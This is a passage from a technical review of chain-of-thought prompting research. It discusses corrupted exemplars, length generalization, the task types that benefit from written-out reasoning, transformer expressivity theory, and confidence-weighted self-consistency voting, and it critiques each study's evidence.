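| Exemplars | PaLM | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | Flan-PaLM |
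|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.0% | 15.4% | 15.2% | 21.8% |
| Valid chains | 37.0% | 48.5% | 54.5% | 63.8% |
| Invalid chains | 31.8% | 39.5% | 51.5% | 64.4% |
| Chains out of order | 24.1% | 23.1% | 31.0% | 64.2% |
| Irrelevant chains | 16.4% | 11.0% | 16.2% | 64.5% |

According to the paper, invalid chains preserve 80 to 90% of the performance of valid ones. For text-davinci-002 the figure is 81%, but this counts performance the model reaches without any chain, where it scores 15.4%. Invalid chains preserve 73% of the gain from adding chains, which is still a lot given their faulty logic. The model doesn't copy that logic, and when it reaches a right answer, its own steps are almost always sound.

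Valid reasoning in the examples did help text-davinci-002, though less than relevance and order did. The model answered 196 of the 800 questions correctly with only one of the two prompts, 134 with the valid chains and 62 with the invalid ones. That gap is far too large to be chance, so the paper goes too far in suggesting that there is hardly any systematic difference between the prompts.

Text-davinci-002 scored 35.8% when only the numbers in the examples were shuffled, and 25.8% when only the sentences around them were. The model apparently relies more on the wording than on the arithmetic to order its steps.

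The irrelevant chains did worse than no chains with text-davinci-002. Wang, Min and colleagues read 20 of the model's outputs for this prompt and found that 15 did not address the question, often discussing cats and dogs or passengers on buses instead. These exemplars also end in the answer to another problem, so a model that imitates them faithfully will get the question wrong. The low score is therefore evidence that the model follows its exemplars in some respects, since it copied their irrelevance to the question even though it ignored their bad logic.

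None of the corruptions mattered for Flan-PaLM. Its score rose from 21.8% without a chain in the prompt to about 64% with one, whether the chain was valid or irrelevant. Wang, Min and colleagues interpret this as part of a trend in which corrupted exemplars do less harm the more a model has already learned about the task.

A few months before that paper, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, had changed one component of the exemplars at a time. Their main model was PaLM 62B, and these are its scores on GSM8K:

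| Exemplars | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 10.1% |
| Normal chains | 27.4% |
| Greek letters in place of numbers | 25.7% |
| False equations, such as 5 + 3 = 7 | 24.4% |
| Words without equations | 21.5% |
| People and objects that don't match the question | 16.6% |
| Equations without words | 10.0% |

Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh conclude that the steps mainly show the model what to copy into its answer, and do little to teach it how to solve the task. Wang, Min and colleagues object that most of the altered chains are still correct. For example, in the Greek-letter version, the exemplar question contains the same letters as the chain, so the reasoning holds. That result shows that the particular numbers don't matter, but it provides little evidence about the effect of wrong reasoning. The objection doesn't apply to the false equations, which lowered the score by three points, or to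 the mismatched people and objects, which removed most of the gain. In the mismatched example, the question was about Shawn's toys and the chain was about Teddy's cookies.

False steps did far more damage on questions about whether a sentence about sports is plausible. In a normal chain, Jamal Murray is a basketball player and being perfect from the line is part of basketball, so the sentence is plausible. When Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh put false sports into the chains, PaLM 62B's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 46.0%. This was well below the 71.1% it scored when the examples gave only answers, and slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

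The likely reason is that naming the wrong sport in an example changes the rule it teaches. The answer should be yes when the two sports match, but an example that names basketball and soccer and still answers yes teaches the model to say yes when they differ. A wrong sum leaves the method intact, since 5 + 3 = 7 still uses addition where addition is called for.

Critics complained that this work covered only a few, rather easy tasks. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, therefore used BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks on which earlier models had scored below the average human rater. They gave Codex, OpenAI's model for code, three exemplars per task. Averaged over all tasks, Codex scored slightly lower with invalid reasoning chains in the exemplars than with valid ones, but higher than with exemplars that contained only answers.

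In one of their exemplars, the task is to evaluate "not (not not True)", which is False. The invalid chain drops one "not" from the brackets on the grounds that English forbids multiple negatives, then drops another from what remains. The two errors cancel, so the answer is still right. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the reasoning as completely illogical, but that is too strong for this chain, because its explanation of the order of operations is correct and its last step is sound. They also tested only one model, and the ranking of the three prompts varied a lot from task to task.

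While preparing the invalid chains, the researchers noticed that the published exemplars for at least three of the tasks already contained mistakes. In one, −41 changes to −61 halfway through, and the chain then gives (−61) × (−3) as 123, which is the right answer to the original problem. The people who wrote the exemplars confirmed all three errors. Evidently, careful annotators make such mistakes without noticing, and the mistakes aren't apparent from the model's scores.

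Wrong steps can even be useful if the prompt says that they are wrong. *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Chia, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used four exemplars, each with a correct explanation followed by an incorrect one, both labelled. In one exemplar, James writes a 3-page letter to two friends twice a week, which makes 12 pages a week and 12 × 52 = 624 a year. The wrong explanation contains the same calculations in a different order and arrives at 12 pages a year. A program can produce the wrong explanations by shuffling the numbers and names in the correct ones, so no one has to write them by hand.

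Adding the wrong explanations raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K from 69.2% to 79.0% without voting, and from 71.0% to 86.2% with voting. On Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that require combining facts, its accuracy without voting rose from 40.8% to 56.8%.

The size of these gains is doubtful because the ordinary exemplars did unusually badly in the experiments by Chia and colleagues. Voting with ordinary chains added only 1.8 points on GSM8K, and on SVAMP ordinary chains did worse than exemplars that gave only answers. Diao and colleagues had measured 74.2% on GSM8K for gpt-3.5-turbo with the standard eight exemplars. Against that baseline, the gain without voting would be half as large.

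It is also unclear whether the model learns which mistakes to avoid, as Chia and colleagues suggest it does. They compared several kinds of wrong explanation on GSM8K. Invalid reasoning of the kind in the Leah example helped least, at 76.0%, while a story about something else helped most, at 80.2%. We would expect the opposite if the explanations helped by warning the model about errors it might actually make. Some of the gain may come from the longer prompt or the labels.

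### Longer questions and other kinds of question

For grade-school mathematics, the exemplars don't have to come from the same collection as the test questions. Wei and colleagues also tried their three random sets of GSM8K exemplars on MAWPS with LaMDA 137B. Accuracy was between 53.9% and 60.9% with these sets, compared with 57.9% with the hand-written set and 43.2% with exemplars that gave only answers. The mismatch is small, though, because both collections consist of short arithmetic word problems.

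A mismatch in length did more harm. On the task of joining the last letters of words, Wei and colleagues wrote examples with two-word names and then tested longer names. PaLM 540B solved nearly all the two-word names, 94.8% of the three-word ones and 63.0% of the four-word ones. They describe this as successful generalization to longer inputs, which is fair relative to ordinary examples, since those failed on the longer names.

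But the drop from three words to four is too steep for occasional slips in a learned procedure to explain. If PaLM had the same small chance of error on every letter, 94.8% accuracy on three words would imply about 93% on four. Something else must go wrong as the names get longer. The model may tend to stop at the length used in its examples, or make more errors when joining longer strings of unrelated letters.

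The letter scores in the self-consistency paper came from the same kind of test, with two-word names in the exemplars and four-word names in the questions. Voting raised those scores only slightly, so it did little to make up for exemplars that were too short.

*Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested both length and kind of question with Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle in which the model moves blocks one at a time to form the required stacks. A program can generate puzzles of any size and check every plan. In the simplest version, all the blocks start on the table and the goal is a single stack. If A belongs on B and B on C, the model should put B on C and then A on B. The same bottom-up rule works for twenty blocks.

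The researchers wrote exemplars at several levels of generality. The table shows how GPT-4 did with each on 261 of these simple stacking problems.

| Prompt | Problems the prompt is meant for | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | Any | 3.8% |
| "Let's think step by step" | Any | 5.0% |
| Solved Blocksworld problems without reasoning | Any Blocksworld problem | 6.1% |
| Chains that check whether each move is allowed | Any planning problem in the same formal language | 6.9% |
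| Chains that take every stack apart and then rebuild | Any Blocksworld problem | 51.3% |
| Chains that build one stack from blocks on the table | Only the simple version | 59.3% |

Stechly and colleagues conclude that chains of thought help only when they are extremely specific, and that only the most specific prompt keeps anything near the full improvement. The 51.3% in their table fits poorly with this. With 261 problems, each score has a sampling error of about three points, so the eight-point gap between the last two rows could be chance. GPT-4-Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus both scored 37.1% with the general algorithm, up from 19.1% and 10.0% with the question only. An exemplar can apparently be somewhat broader than the question and still work.

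The evidence on length is stronger. The exemplars showed stacks of 2 or 3 blocks, while the test problems had 3 to 20. Accuracy dropped sharply as the stacks grew, whatever the prompt. Self-consistency lowered the scores further. GPT-4-Turbo had similar trouble with longer versions of the letter puzzle, coin flips and arithmetic, although people had used all three to showcase chain-of-thought prompting.

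The drop has two possible explanations. Stechly and colleagues infer that the models matched patterns instead of learning the algorithm. But a model could also have learned the algorithm and lost track of its steps while applying it. Building a stack of 20 blocks means placing 19 of them, and a model that gets each placement right 98% of the time would complete only 68% of such stacks. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) reports that models struggle to track where the blocks are as they carry out a plan, which gives some support to the second explanation. It also describes answers that match the exemplars in style but fail to solve the problem, which fits either explanation.

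Exemplars were appealing because a few short solutions would cover a whole kind of task. If they cover only problems of about the same size, someone has to write new ones for each size or find a model that doesn't depend on them. Stating the rule may not solve this either. In *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (2026), giving models explicit rules for rewriting a statement in a logically equivalent form, with explanations and formulas, produced small and inconsistent gains.

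### Teaching a procedure or calling up a known skill

Wei and colleagues presented their method as a way for models to learn from a few examples. Wang, Min and colleagues propose instead that the model learned to reason in training, and that the exemplars mostly show it what form the output should take, with steps that are in order and about the question. This would explain why false arithmetic in the exemplars lowers accuracy so little, and why Kojima and colleagues scored about as high on GSM8K with one added sentence as with two exemplars.

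The best evidence for this account comes from school mathematics, which is plentiful in training data. This is a weakness because a model that already knows how to add and subtract has nothing to learn from an exemplar, so spoiling the exemplar can't show whether the model is able to learn from one. Wang, Min and colleagues accept this. They write that their findings do not diminish the potential for learning from a prompt, and they ask for tests on tasks that models know less about.

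Blocksworld comes closer to such a test, and its results show that the form of the output is not enough. GPT-4 scored only 6.9% with chains that check each move, even though those chains are about the blocks and proceed step by step in order. Only chains that contained a way to build the stack made a large difference. The sports questions also suggest that the content of the exemplars matters. PaLM 62B could answer most of these questions without any chain, so it would have kept most of its accuracy if it had taken only the format from its exemplars, but exemplars with a false rule pulled it below chance.

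A defender of the format account can reply that GPT-4's training data surely covered Blocksworld, so the stacking chains may have triggered a method it had already learned. That is possible, but if almost any success could count as recall, the account is hard to refute. Corrupted stacking exemplars would be a more informative test than corrupted arithmetic ones. If GPT-4 still built correct stacks when given chains with a false stacking rule, it must have learned the correct rule before the prompt.

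Controlling the training data also removes the doubt about prior knowledge. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained models from scratch to apply two operations to strings of letters. One shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each training example shows two operations in a row, including the intermediate result.

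The models got the whole chain and answer right every time on combinations of operations they had seen in training. They did so only 0.01% of the time on new combinations of familiar operations, and never with an operation they had not seen. Models trained on two operations in only one order, then tested on the reverse order, always wrote the wrong intermediate step but still reached the right answer, because the order does not affect the result. Further training with a tiny share of the unseen kind, about 0.015%, was generally enough for a model to learn it quickly.

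Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit on the expected error. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R_test ≤ R_train + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here R_test is the expected error on test questions, R_train is the average error on the n training examples, and B is the largest possible error on a single question. Δ measures how far the test questions differ from the training data, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. The upper limit on test error rises with Δ, but the error itself need not rise. Once Δ reaches 0.5, the limit is at least B, which no model's error can exceed anyway. The evidence for brittleness therefore comes from the experiments.

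Those experiments measure how far a question is from the training data, whereas the letter puzzle and Blocksworld measure how far it is from the exemplars in the prompt. The models trained from scratch had at most 3 billion parameters and were trained only on letter strings, so their failures are weak evidence about whether a large model can pick up a new procedure from an exemplar. Zhao and colleagues report the same dependence on training data when they fine-tuned two larger models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, but this result also concerns training rather than prompts.

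*Position* (2025), a paper on the pitfalls of testing base models for reasoning, argues that a base model's invalid conclusions can't be called reasoning errors, because it was trained only to continue text and nothing in that training gave it the aim of drawing valid conclusions. For example, given "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner" and "Sam made dinner", a base model may well continue with "Ann had lunch", which doesn't follow. PaLM was a base model, so its scores with invalid exemplars are good evidence of which prompts lead to right answers, but much weaker evidence of whether it understood the logic in them.

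## Which tasks gain from written-out steps, and why (2022 to 2025)

Most of the experiments so far used math problems or puzzles that take several operations to solve. People also reason when they interpret a text or judge whether a claim is plausible. According to *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024), many readers of this literature came to expect written steps to help with nearly all such tasks. The first contrary evidence appeared in May 2022, four months after the original paper.

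### Questions about a text

Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, tested four models on three tasks with 250 questions each. One task gives a list of made-up facts, such as "Danielle is a student" and "Mary hangs out with Danielle", and asks who hangs out with a student. Another gives four paragraphs, two of them misleading, and asks a question that requires combining the other two. The third, e-SNLI, asks whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Each cell gives accuracy with answer-only exemplars, followed by accuracy with exemplars that explain before answering.

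| Model | Made-up facts | Misleading paragraphs | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, an open model from Meta | 40.5 → 29.6 | 49.7 → 52.6 | 44.0 → 39.3 |
| GPT-3 (davinci) | 49.5 → 47.1 | 49.1 → 54.1 | 43.3 → 40.4 |
| text-davinci-001 | 54.8 → 58.5 | 53.2 → 58.2 | 56.8 → 41.8 |
| text-davinci-002 | 72.0 → 86.9 | 77.7 → 82.4 | 69.1 → 75.6 |

The three weaker models lost accuracy in five of their nine comparisons. Only text-davinci-002 gained on every task, and its e-SNLI gain is uncertain because the scores varied widely with the choice of examples. When text-davinci-001 answered before explaining, it scored 59.4% on e-SNLI. Explaining first had apparently made its answers less accurate.

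The explanations often misreported the text. Asked for the length of an artist's best-known manga, text-davinci-001 named the right manga but gave 64 volumes, the figure for a different one, instead of the 24 stated in the passage. On the made-up facts, 73% of its explanations were accurate, and only 65% supported the answer that followed, whereas in a math problem the last line of working usually determines the answer. Ye and Durrett point out that the tasks with large gains in earlier work resembled computer programs, while theirs depend on reading a given text correctly.

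Wang and colleagues found that voting more than made up for the accuracy lost on RTE when the model wrote out its steps. They ran the same comparison on other language tests with PaLM 540B.

| Test | Answer only | One greedy chain | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 85.8% | 81.0% | 88.4% |
| RTE | 84.8% | 79.1% | 86.3% |
| ANLI, part 1 | 69.1% | 68.8% | 78.5% |
| ANLI, part 2 | 55.8% | 58.9% | 64.5% |
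| ANLI, part 3 | 55.8% | 60.6% | 63.4% |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 71.3% | 74.2% | 78.4% |
| HotpotQA (exact answers) | 27.1% | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Voting came out ahead on every test, and Wang and colleagues call it a reliable way to add explanations to a prompt. But they took no vote among the direct answers, which would have required varying the exemplars or their order instead of resampling from one prompt. Such a vote might erase the small leads of 2.6 points on e-SNLI and 1.5 on RTE, but it is less likely to erase the nine-point lead on the first part of ANLI. In the follow-up paper, chains with a vote still did worse than a single direct answer on film reviews and paraphrases.

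### Pooled results by type of task

Sprague and colleagues searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences to see where written-out steps help in general. Of these, 516 mentioned chain of thought at least twice, and 110 compared it with direct answering on the same model and data. Those 110 papers contained 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets. When a paper tried several prompts, the team used the best chain-of-thought prompt and the best direct-answer prompt. They left out self-consistency and other methods that call the model more than once.

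Written-out steps raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or tracking objects, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with steps and 56.1 without. Many of those that did gain involved some calculation. For example, a test of spatial reasoning required the model to count the moves in each direction.

Published papers are an uneven sample, so the team also tested 14 models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 20 datasets. The prompts contained no examples, and the models used greedy decoding. The team uses "soft reasoning" for questions in ordinary language that take more than a simple inference, such as those in murder mysteries and law-school admission tests.

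| Type of task | Direct answer, average | With steps, average | GPT-4o, direct → steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6% | 50.2% | 36.5 → 63.3 |
| Symbolic | 45.2% | 56.1% | 55.7 → 68.3 |
| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | 82.9 → 88.6 |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3% | 60.3% | 65.9 → 74.0 |
| Commonsense | 74.8% | 75.7% | 87.3 → 87.7 |

The table understates the gain in mathematics. One of its four math datasets is GPQA, where every model scored between 18% and 29% with or without steps, about what guessing would give. Without GPQA, the average gain rises from about 28 points to 37.

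The average for soft reasoning includes gains of about eight points each for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a loss of five for Qwen 2 7B. On the murder mysteries, GPT-4o rose from 70.8% to 87.6%. Sprague and colleagues call these stories partly symbolic because they follow a rule that the murderer is whoever has a motive, the means and an opportunity. That description is reasonable, but it makes "symbolic" broad enough to include some of the exceptions.

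Some of the smaller gains come from formatting. On the harder part of ARC, GPT-4o mini appeared to gain almost 11 points from steps, but the grading program could find no answer in 10% of its direct responses. The reverse happened on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, where the program found no answer in 13% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses with steps, compared with 1% of its direct ones.

Sprague and colleagues divided the questions in MMLU, a benchmark covering many subjects, by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. Questions with an equals sign in either place accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain from written-out steps. Subjects such as business also gained, because their questions often involve sums of money. The equals sign is only partly useful for deciding in advance when to ask for steps, since it may first appear in the response.

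Adding examples to the prompt hardly changed which tasks benefited from written-out steps. The one clear exception was a puzzle about allocating people to teams. With no example, writing out steps lowered the score of Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, from 66.8% to 65.2%, but with a single hand-written example it raised the score from 63.6% to 89.2%. The researchers think the last step of the puzzle is hard to explain in an instruction and clearer in a worked example.

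To find out what the steps contribute, the team split problems into a plan and its execution. For GSM8K, the plan was a short Python program written by the model. The model then either gave the answer directly, worked through the program step by step, or passed it to a Python interpreter. On most tests, the plan alone explained little of the gain. Working through it helped much more, and running it in the interpreter usually helped more still. This agrees with the 2022 tests on LaMDA, in which adding a calculator removed more than half of the advantage that sentences had over bare equations.

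Sprague and colleagues conclude that written-out steps mainly help a model carry out and keep track of operations. They also note that a fair comparison would give direct answering the same amount of computation, for instance by taking a vote over several prompts. The gains on mathematics would probably remain under that comparison, but the two-point average gain on soft reasoning might not.

### Tasks on which steps do harm

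Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, took six tasks from psychology on which people do worse when they deliberate or put their thoughts into words. They predicted that models would do worse too, but only on the three tasks where the reason for the human failure also applies to a model.

In the first task, the model sees sequences that follow hidden rules and judges whether new sequences fit. GPT-4o scored 94.0% when it answered directly and 62.5% when it wrote out steps. A method that explores several partial lines of reasoning reached only 64.6%, so one unlucky chain does not explain the lower score. The paper's largest drop, 36.3 points, is weaker evidence because it comes from comparing GPT-4o with a different model, OpenAI's o1-preview.

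Writing out steps also made models worse at recognizing faces. All six models tested scored lower, although one model's drop could be due to chance. GPT-4o fell from 64.0% to 51.2%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell only from 97.8% to 94.8%. Liu and colleagues attribute the drops to language being too coarse to describe the images.

The clearest case of written-out steps hurting performance is a task with exceptions to a rule. The model sorts ten vehicles into two groups, gets feedback after each, and repeats the list until it makes no mistakes or has tried 15 times. One feature predicts the right group for 80% of the vehicles, but each vehicle also has a unique color. Since all the earlier answers stay in the prompt, the model can use the color to look up each vehicle's group. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes when it answered directly and 12.5 when it wrote out steps. With steps, it got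 stuck at about eight vehicles out of ten, the same score it would get by relying only on the feature that is right 80% of the time.

On the other three tasks, the researchers expected no such harm. Writing out steps raised GPT-4o's accuracy at spotting contradictions from about 52% to 94% on two datasets. The steps made no significant difference on a puzzle about tilting cups of water, and they helped most models choose the best of four apartments from long lists of features. People do badly at the apartment task because they can't remember all the features, but a model has the whole list in its prompt.

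Liu and colleagues call the evidence for their rule overwhelming, but six tasks are too few to support that. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus lost several points on most of the contradiction questions, where the rule predicted no harm. The researchers also acknowledge that they may have removed the effect from the last three tasks when adapting them for models. The rule is still useful for choosing which tasks to test.

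Disrupting a learned association is sometimes useful. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the idea that implicit bias tests measure the same kind of statistical learning as the hidden-rule task. In some settings, reasoning before answering reduced measured bias by up to 91%.

Some recent models have a "thinking" mode that users can turn off, so later tests could compare the same model with and without it. The results vary even among tasks outside mathematics. In *PerSo* (2026), a test of how well models understand people in persuasive conversations, thinking helped Qwen 3.5 recognize emotions but lowered its scores on beliefs at all three model sizes, by 1.5 to 2.5 points, which may be noise. The 35-billion-parameter version's score on intentions fell further, from 73.75% to 66.5%. *BrainBench* (2026) reports gains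 on questions about what a speaker means and losses on some trick questions about wording and physics, where the first intuition is sometimes right.

Written-out steps can also hurt performance on tasks with exact rules. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested operations on characters, such as recognizing palindromes, and found that Qwen3.6-27B did better without thinking when it had one exemplar. For Gemma4-31B, turning thinking on or off made almost no difference on four tasks it already solved nearly perfectly. A model may gain little from steps on a task it can do directly, as results on the one-step word problems showed in 2022.

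Accuracy often rises with the length of the reasoning and then falls, according to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026). *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) finds that long reasoning is associated with wrong answers on questions about what other people believe. Limiting the number of thinking tokens reduced this problem, which suggests that length causes some of the errors, although harder questions could also lead to both longer reasoning and more errors.

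### Why serial problems need written steps

All these models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel but needs the previous layer's output first. The number of layers therefore limits how many sequential operations the model can perform before it produces the next token, however long the question is.

Take the coin-flip task again, with six people and a coin that starts heads up.

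| Person | Action | Coin afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Flips | Tails |
| Ben | Leaves it | Tails |
| Cara | Flips | Heads |
| Dan | Flips | Tails |
| Eva | Leaves it | Tails |
| Finn | Flips | Heads |

Write 0 for heads and 1 for tails, and let fₜ be 1 if person t flips the coin and 0 if not. The state after person t is

sₜ = (sₜ₋₁ + fₜ) mod 2

If the model writes down the state after each person, every step needs only the previous state and one action. Six hundred people would take a hundred times as many steps as six, but no extra layers, because the model can read the previous state from the text. A row of dots would not record the state, which may be one reason dots did not help LaMDA.

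*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that transformers with a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits for each stored number can solve only problems in the class AC⁰ when they answer directly. This class contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve when their depth is fixed and their size grows moderately with the input. Deciding whether the number of coin flips is odd or even is outside this class. With T written steps, such a transformer can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve, provided that its internal vectors grow slowly with the length of the input. Tracking the coin takes a few gates per person, so a chain whose length is proportional to the number of people is enough.

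The coin problem is hard only under that strict assumption about precision. Under looser assumptions, the limit is a larger class, TC⁰, whose circuits can solve the problem by counting the flips. A harder example is squaring a number, keeping the remainder after dividing by another number, and repeating this many times, which has no known general shortcut. In the paper's experiments, written steps greatly improved accuracy on this task and on others that are hard to do in parallel, especially for transformers with few layers.

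Two earlier papers reached related results. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, prove that a transformer of constant size can solve two basic kinds of math problem by writing out the derivation. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a transformer gains little if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length (about ten steps for a thousand tokens), but gains real power on sequential problems if the number grows in proportion to the length.

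This theory fits the pooled results well. Arithmetic and formal logic require operations that depend on one another, while a commonsense question usually depends on knowing or noticing something. More serial computation can't supply a missing fact, and it may not help a model discover a rule. *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (Gendron, Witbrock and colleagues, 2023) found that techniques that had improved other kinds of reasoning did not help significantly when models had to infer a pattern from a few examples.

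But the theorems explain less about trained models than the fit suggests, because the limits on direct answers concern inputs that grow without bound. A model could solve the coin problem by combining people in pairs, since two flips cancel out, and then combining the pairs. For 1,024 people that takes ten rounds, fewer than the dozens of layers in a large model. GSM8K problems need at most eight steps, so the number of layers alone probably doesn't explain why models failed them when answering directly. More likely, training had not taught them to do all the steps internally.

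The positive results prove that suitable parameters exist, but not that training finds them. Wang and colleagues gave models exemplars with two coin flips and then asked about four. PaLM 540B was right 88.2% of the time with a single greedily decoded chain and 91.2% with a vote over sampled chains, while LaMDA 137B scored 72.4% and 73.5%. Four flips are trivial for the transformer in the proofs, but LaMDA got more than a quarter of the questions wrong even with its steps written out.

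The theorems also don't establish whether a trained model relies on the steps it writes. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) estimated how likely Qwen3 models were to succeed from each point in a response. With thinking turned on, 61% of responses had a high estimate from the first step onwards, up from 24% without it. The paper concludes that such problems are effectively solved before the response begins, but the later steps may still be necessary, because the estimate assumes that the model goes on to write them. For example, a model that tracked coins perfectly, but only by writing down each flip, would also have a high chance of success from its first word.

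## Weighted votes, early stopping and answers that cannot be counted (2022 to 2026)

A plain vote gives careless and careful reasoning paths the same weight and draws as many paths for an easy question as for a hard one. It also counts two answers together only if they match, so two spellings of a name split the vote. Researchers have tried to improve all three rules. The evidence that early stopping saves samples is stronger than the evidence that weighting raises accuracy.

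### Weights from a verifier or from the model itself

In a weighted vote, each path adds a weight wᵢ to its answer's total instead of 1:

â = argmaxₐ Σᵢ wᵢ · 1(aᵢ = a)

Li, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier*, weighted each path's vote by a verifier's estimate of the probability that the path is correct. They trained the verifier much as Cobbe and colleagues had, on paths sampled for 1,000 questions per task, all with known answers. In one test problem, Mark pays $1,800 for each of three packs of cards and finds cards worth $6,500 in total. The plain vote gave his profit as $6,500, but the weighted vote gave $1,100, which accounts for the $5,400 he paid.

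Their full method, DiVeRSe, samples 20 paths from each of five prompts. The table shows GSM8K accuracy with these 100 paths.

| Model | Plain vote | Path the verifier scores highest | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci) | 21.3% | 27.0% | 30.6% |
| text-davinci-002 | 61.3% | 62.7% | 68.9% |
| code-davinci-002 | 80.0% | 65.9% | 82.3% |

With code-davinci-002, using the verifier to pick a single path scored 14 points lower than voting, but using the same verifier's scores to weight the votes improved the result. A verifier can therefore be useful in a vote even if it is too unreliable to select the answer by itself. The gain from weighting shrank from 9.3 points to 2.3 as the language model improved. Li and colleagues report a larger total gain of 5.6 points for code-davinci-002, but 3.3 of those came from using five prompts instead of one.

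On CLUTRR, a test of working out family relationships from stories, the weighted vote raised the accuracy of code-davinci-002 from 43.8% to 95.9% and that of the much weaker davinci from 45.9% to 92.5%. Since accuracy hardly depended on the language model, the verifier had probably learned the task itself from its 1,000 training questions.

Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, have the model rate its own paths, which avoids training a verifier. After each path, their method, CISC, asks the model whether the answer is correct and records the probability it gives to "1" rather than "0". This adds about 20 tokens to the input and one to the output. A formula called a softmax then turns the ratings cᵢ into weights:

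wᵢ = exp(cᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ / T)

T is again a temperature, but here it controls how much the ratings matter. A very high T gives every path the same weight, and a T near zero makes the answer depend only on the highest-rated path.

Suppose that five paths for the bicycle question split three to two in favor of the wrong answer, 40, with these invented ratings:

| Answer | Ratings of its paths | Plain vote | Sum of ratings | Softmax, T = 1 | Softmax, T = 0.2 |
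|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 3 | 1.5 | 53% | 24% |
| 25 | 0.7, 0.9 | 2 | 1.6 | 47% | 76% |

Using the ratings directly as weights, as DiVeRSe does, narrowly overturns the vote. The softmax overturns it at T = 0.2 but not at T = 1, so the result depends on the choice of T. Taubenfeld and colleagues tuned T for each model on a tenth of their questions.

On average across nine models and four benchmarks, ten weighted paths were as accurate as 18.6 unweighted ones. With ten paths each, the weighted vote was 1.1% more accurate in relative terms, which is less than one percentage point for a model that gets 80% of questions right. Without the softmax, ten weighted paths were only as accurate as 14.8 unweighted ones.

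A confidence rating can be accurate on average and still be useless for voting. Suppose a model gets 95% of easy questions and 5% of hard ones right, and rates every path 0.95 on the easy questions and 0.05 on the hard ones. The ratings are perfectly calibrated, but all paths for the same question get the same weight. Weighting helps when right paths get higher ratings than wrong paths for the same question. In CISC, the right path had the higher rating in 62.3% of pairs of one right and one wrong path, where guessing would give 50%. When the model wrote 0 or 1 as its rating, the figure was 52.2%, although those ratings were the best calibrated.

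### Confidence in the tokens, and answers that reappear

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, measure confidence from the token probabilities, without asking the model anything. Their method, DeepConf, scores the token at position t by the k most probable candidates there:

Cₜ = −(1/k) Σⱼ log Pₜ(j)

When the model is confident, one candidate token takes nearly all the probability and the others have very negative logarithms, which makes the score high. DeepConf averages the scores over windows of 2,048 tokens and rates each path by its lowest-scoring windows or by its last 2,048 tokens. It can then keep only the best-rated 10% or 90% of paths for a weighted vote.

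The experiments covered 14 combinations of model and test, with 512 paths per question. Weighting all the paths by their average confidence never changed accuracy by more than 0.4 points. Keeping only the 10% of paths with the most confident endings had larger effects, sometimes for the worse. On HMMT, a high-school mathematics competition, it raised DeepSeek-8B's accuracy from 69.6% to 83.9% but lowered that of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, from 92.9% to 88.9%. HMMT has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. The median change over all 14 combinations was a gain of about one point.

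DeepConf can also abandon a path midway if the path's confidence falls below a threshold, which it sets from 16 complete paths for the same question. Another rule stops all sampling once one answer has 95% of the weighted vote. On AIME 2025, the two rules together cut GPT-OSS-120B's output by 84.7% and slightly raised its accuracy.

The least confident window may be a weak indicator of correctness. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, sampled 16 paths per problem from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. When a right and a wrong path to the same MATH problem were compared, DeepConf's score was higher for the right path 58.5% of the time, but the shorter path was the right one 71.5% of the time. With the effect of length removed, the score did no better than guessing. Confidence drifts slowly over a path, so a longer path has more chances to reach a low point.

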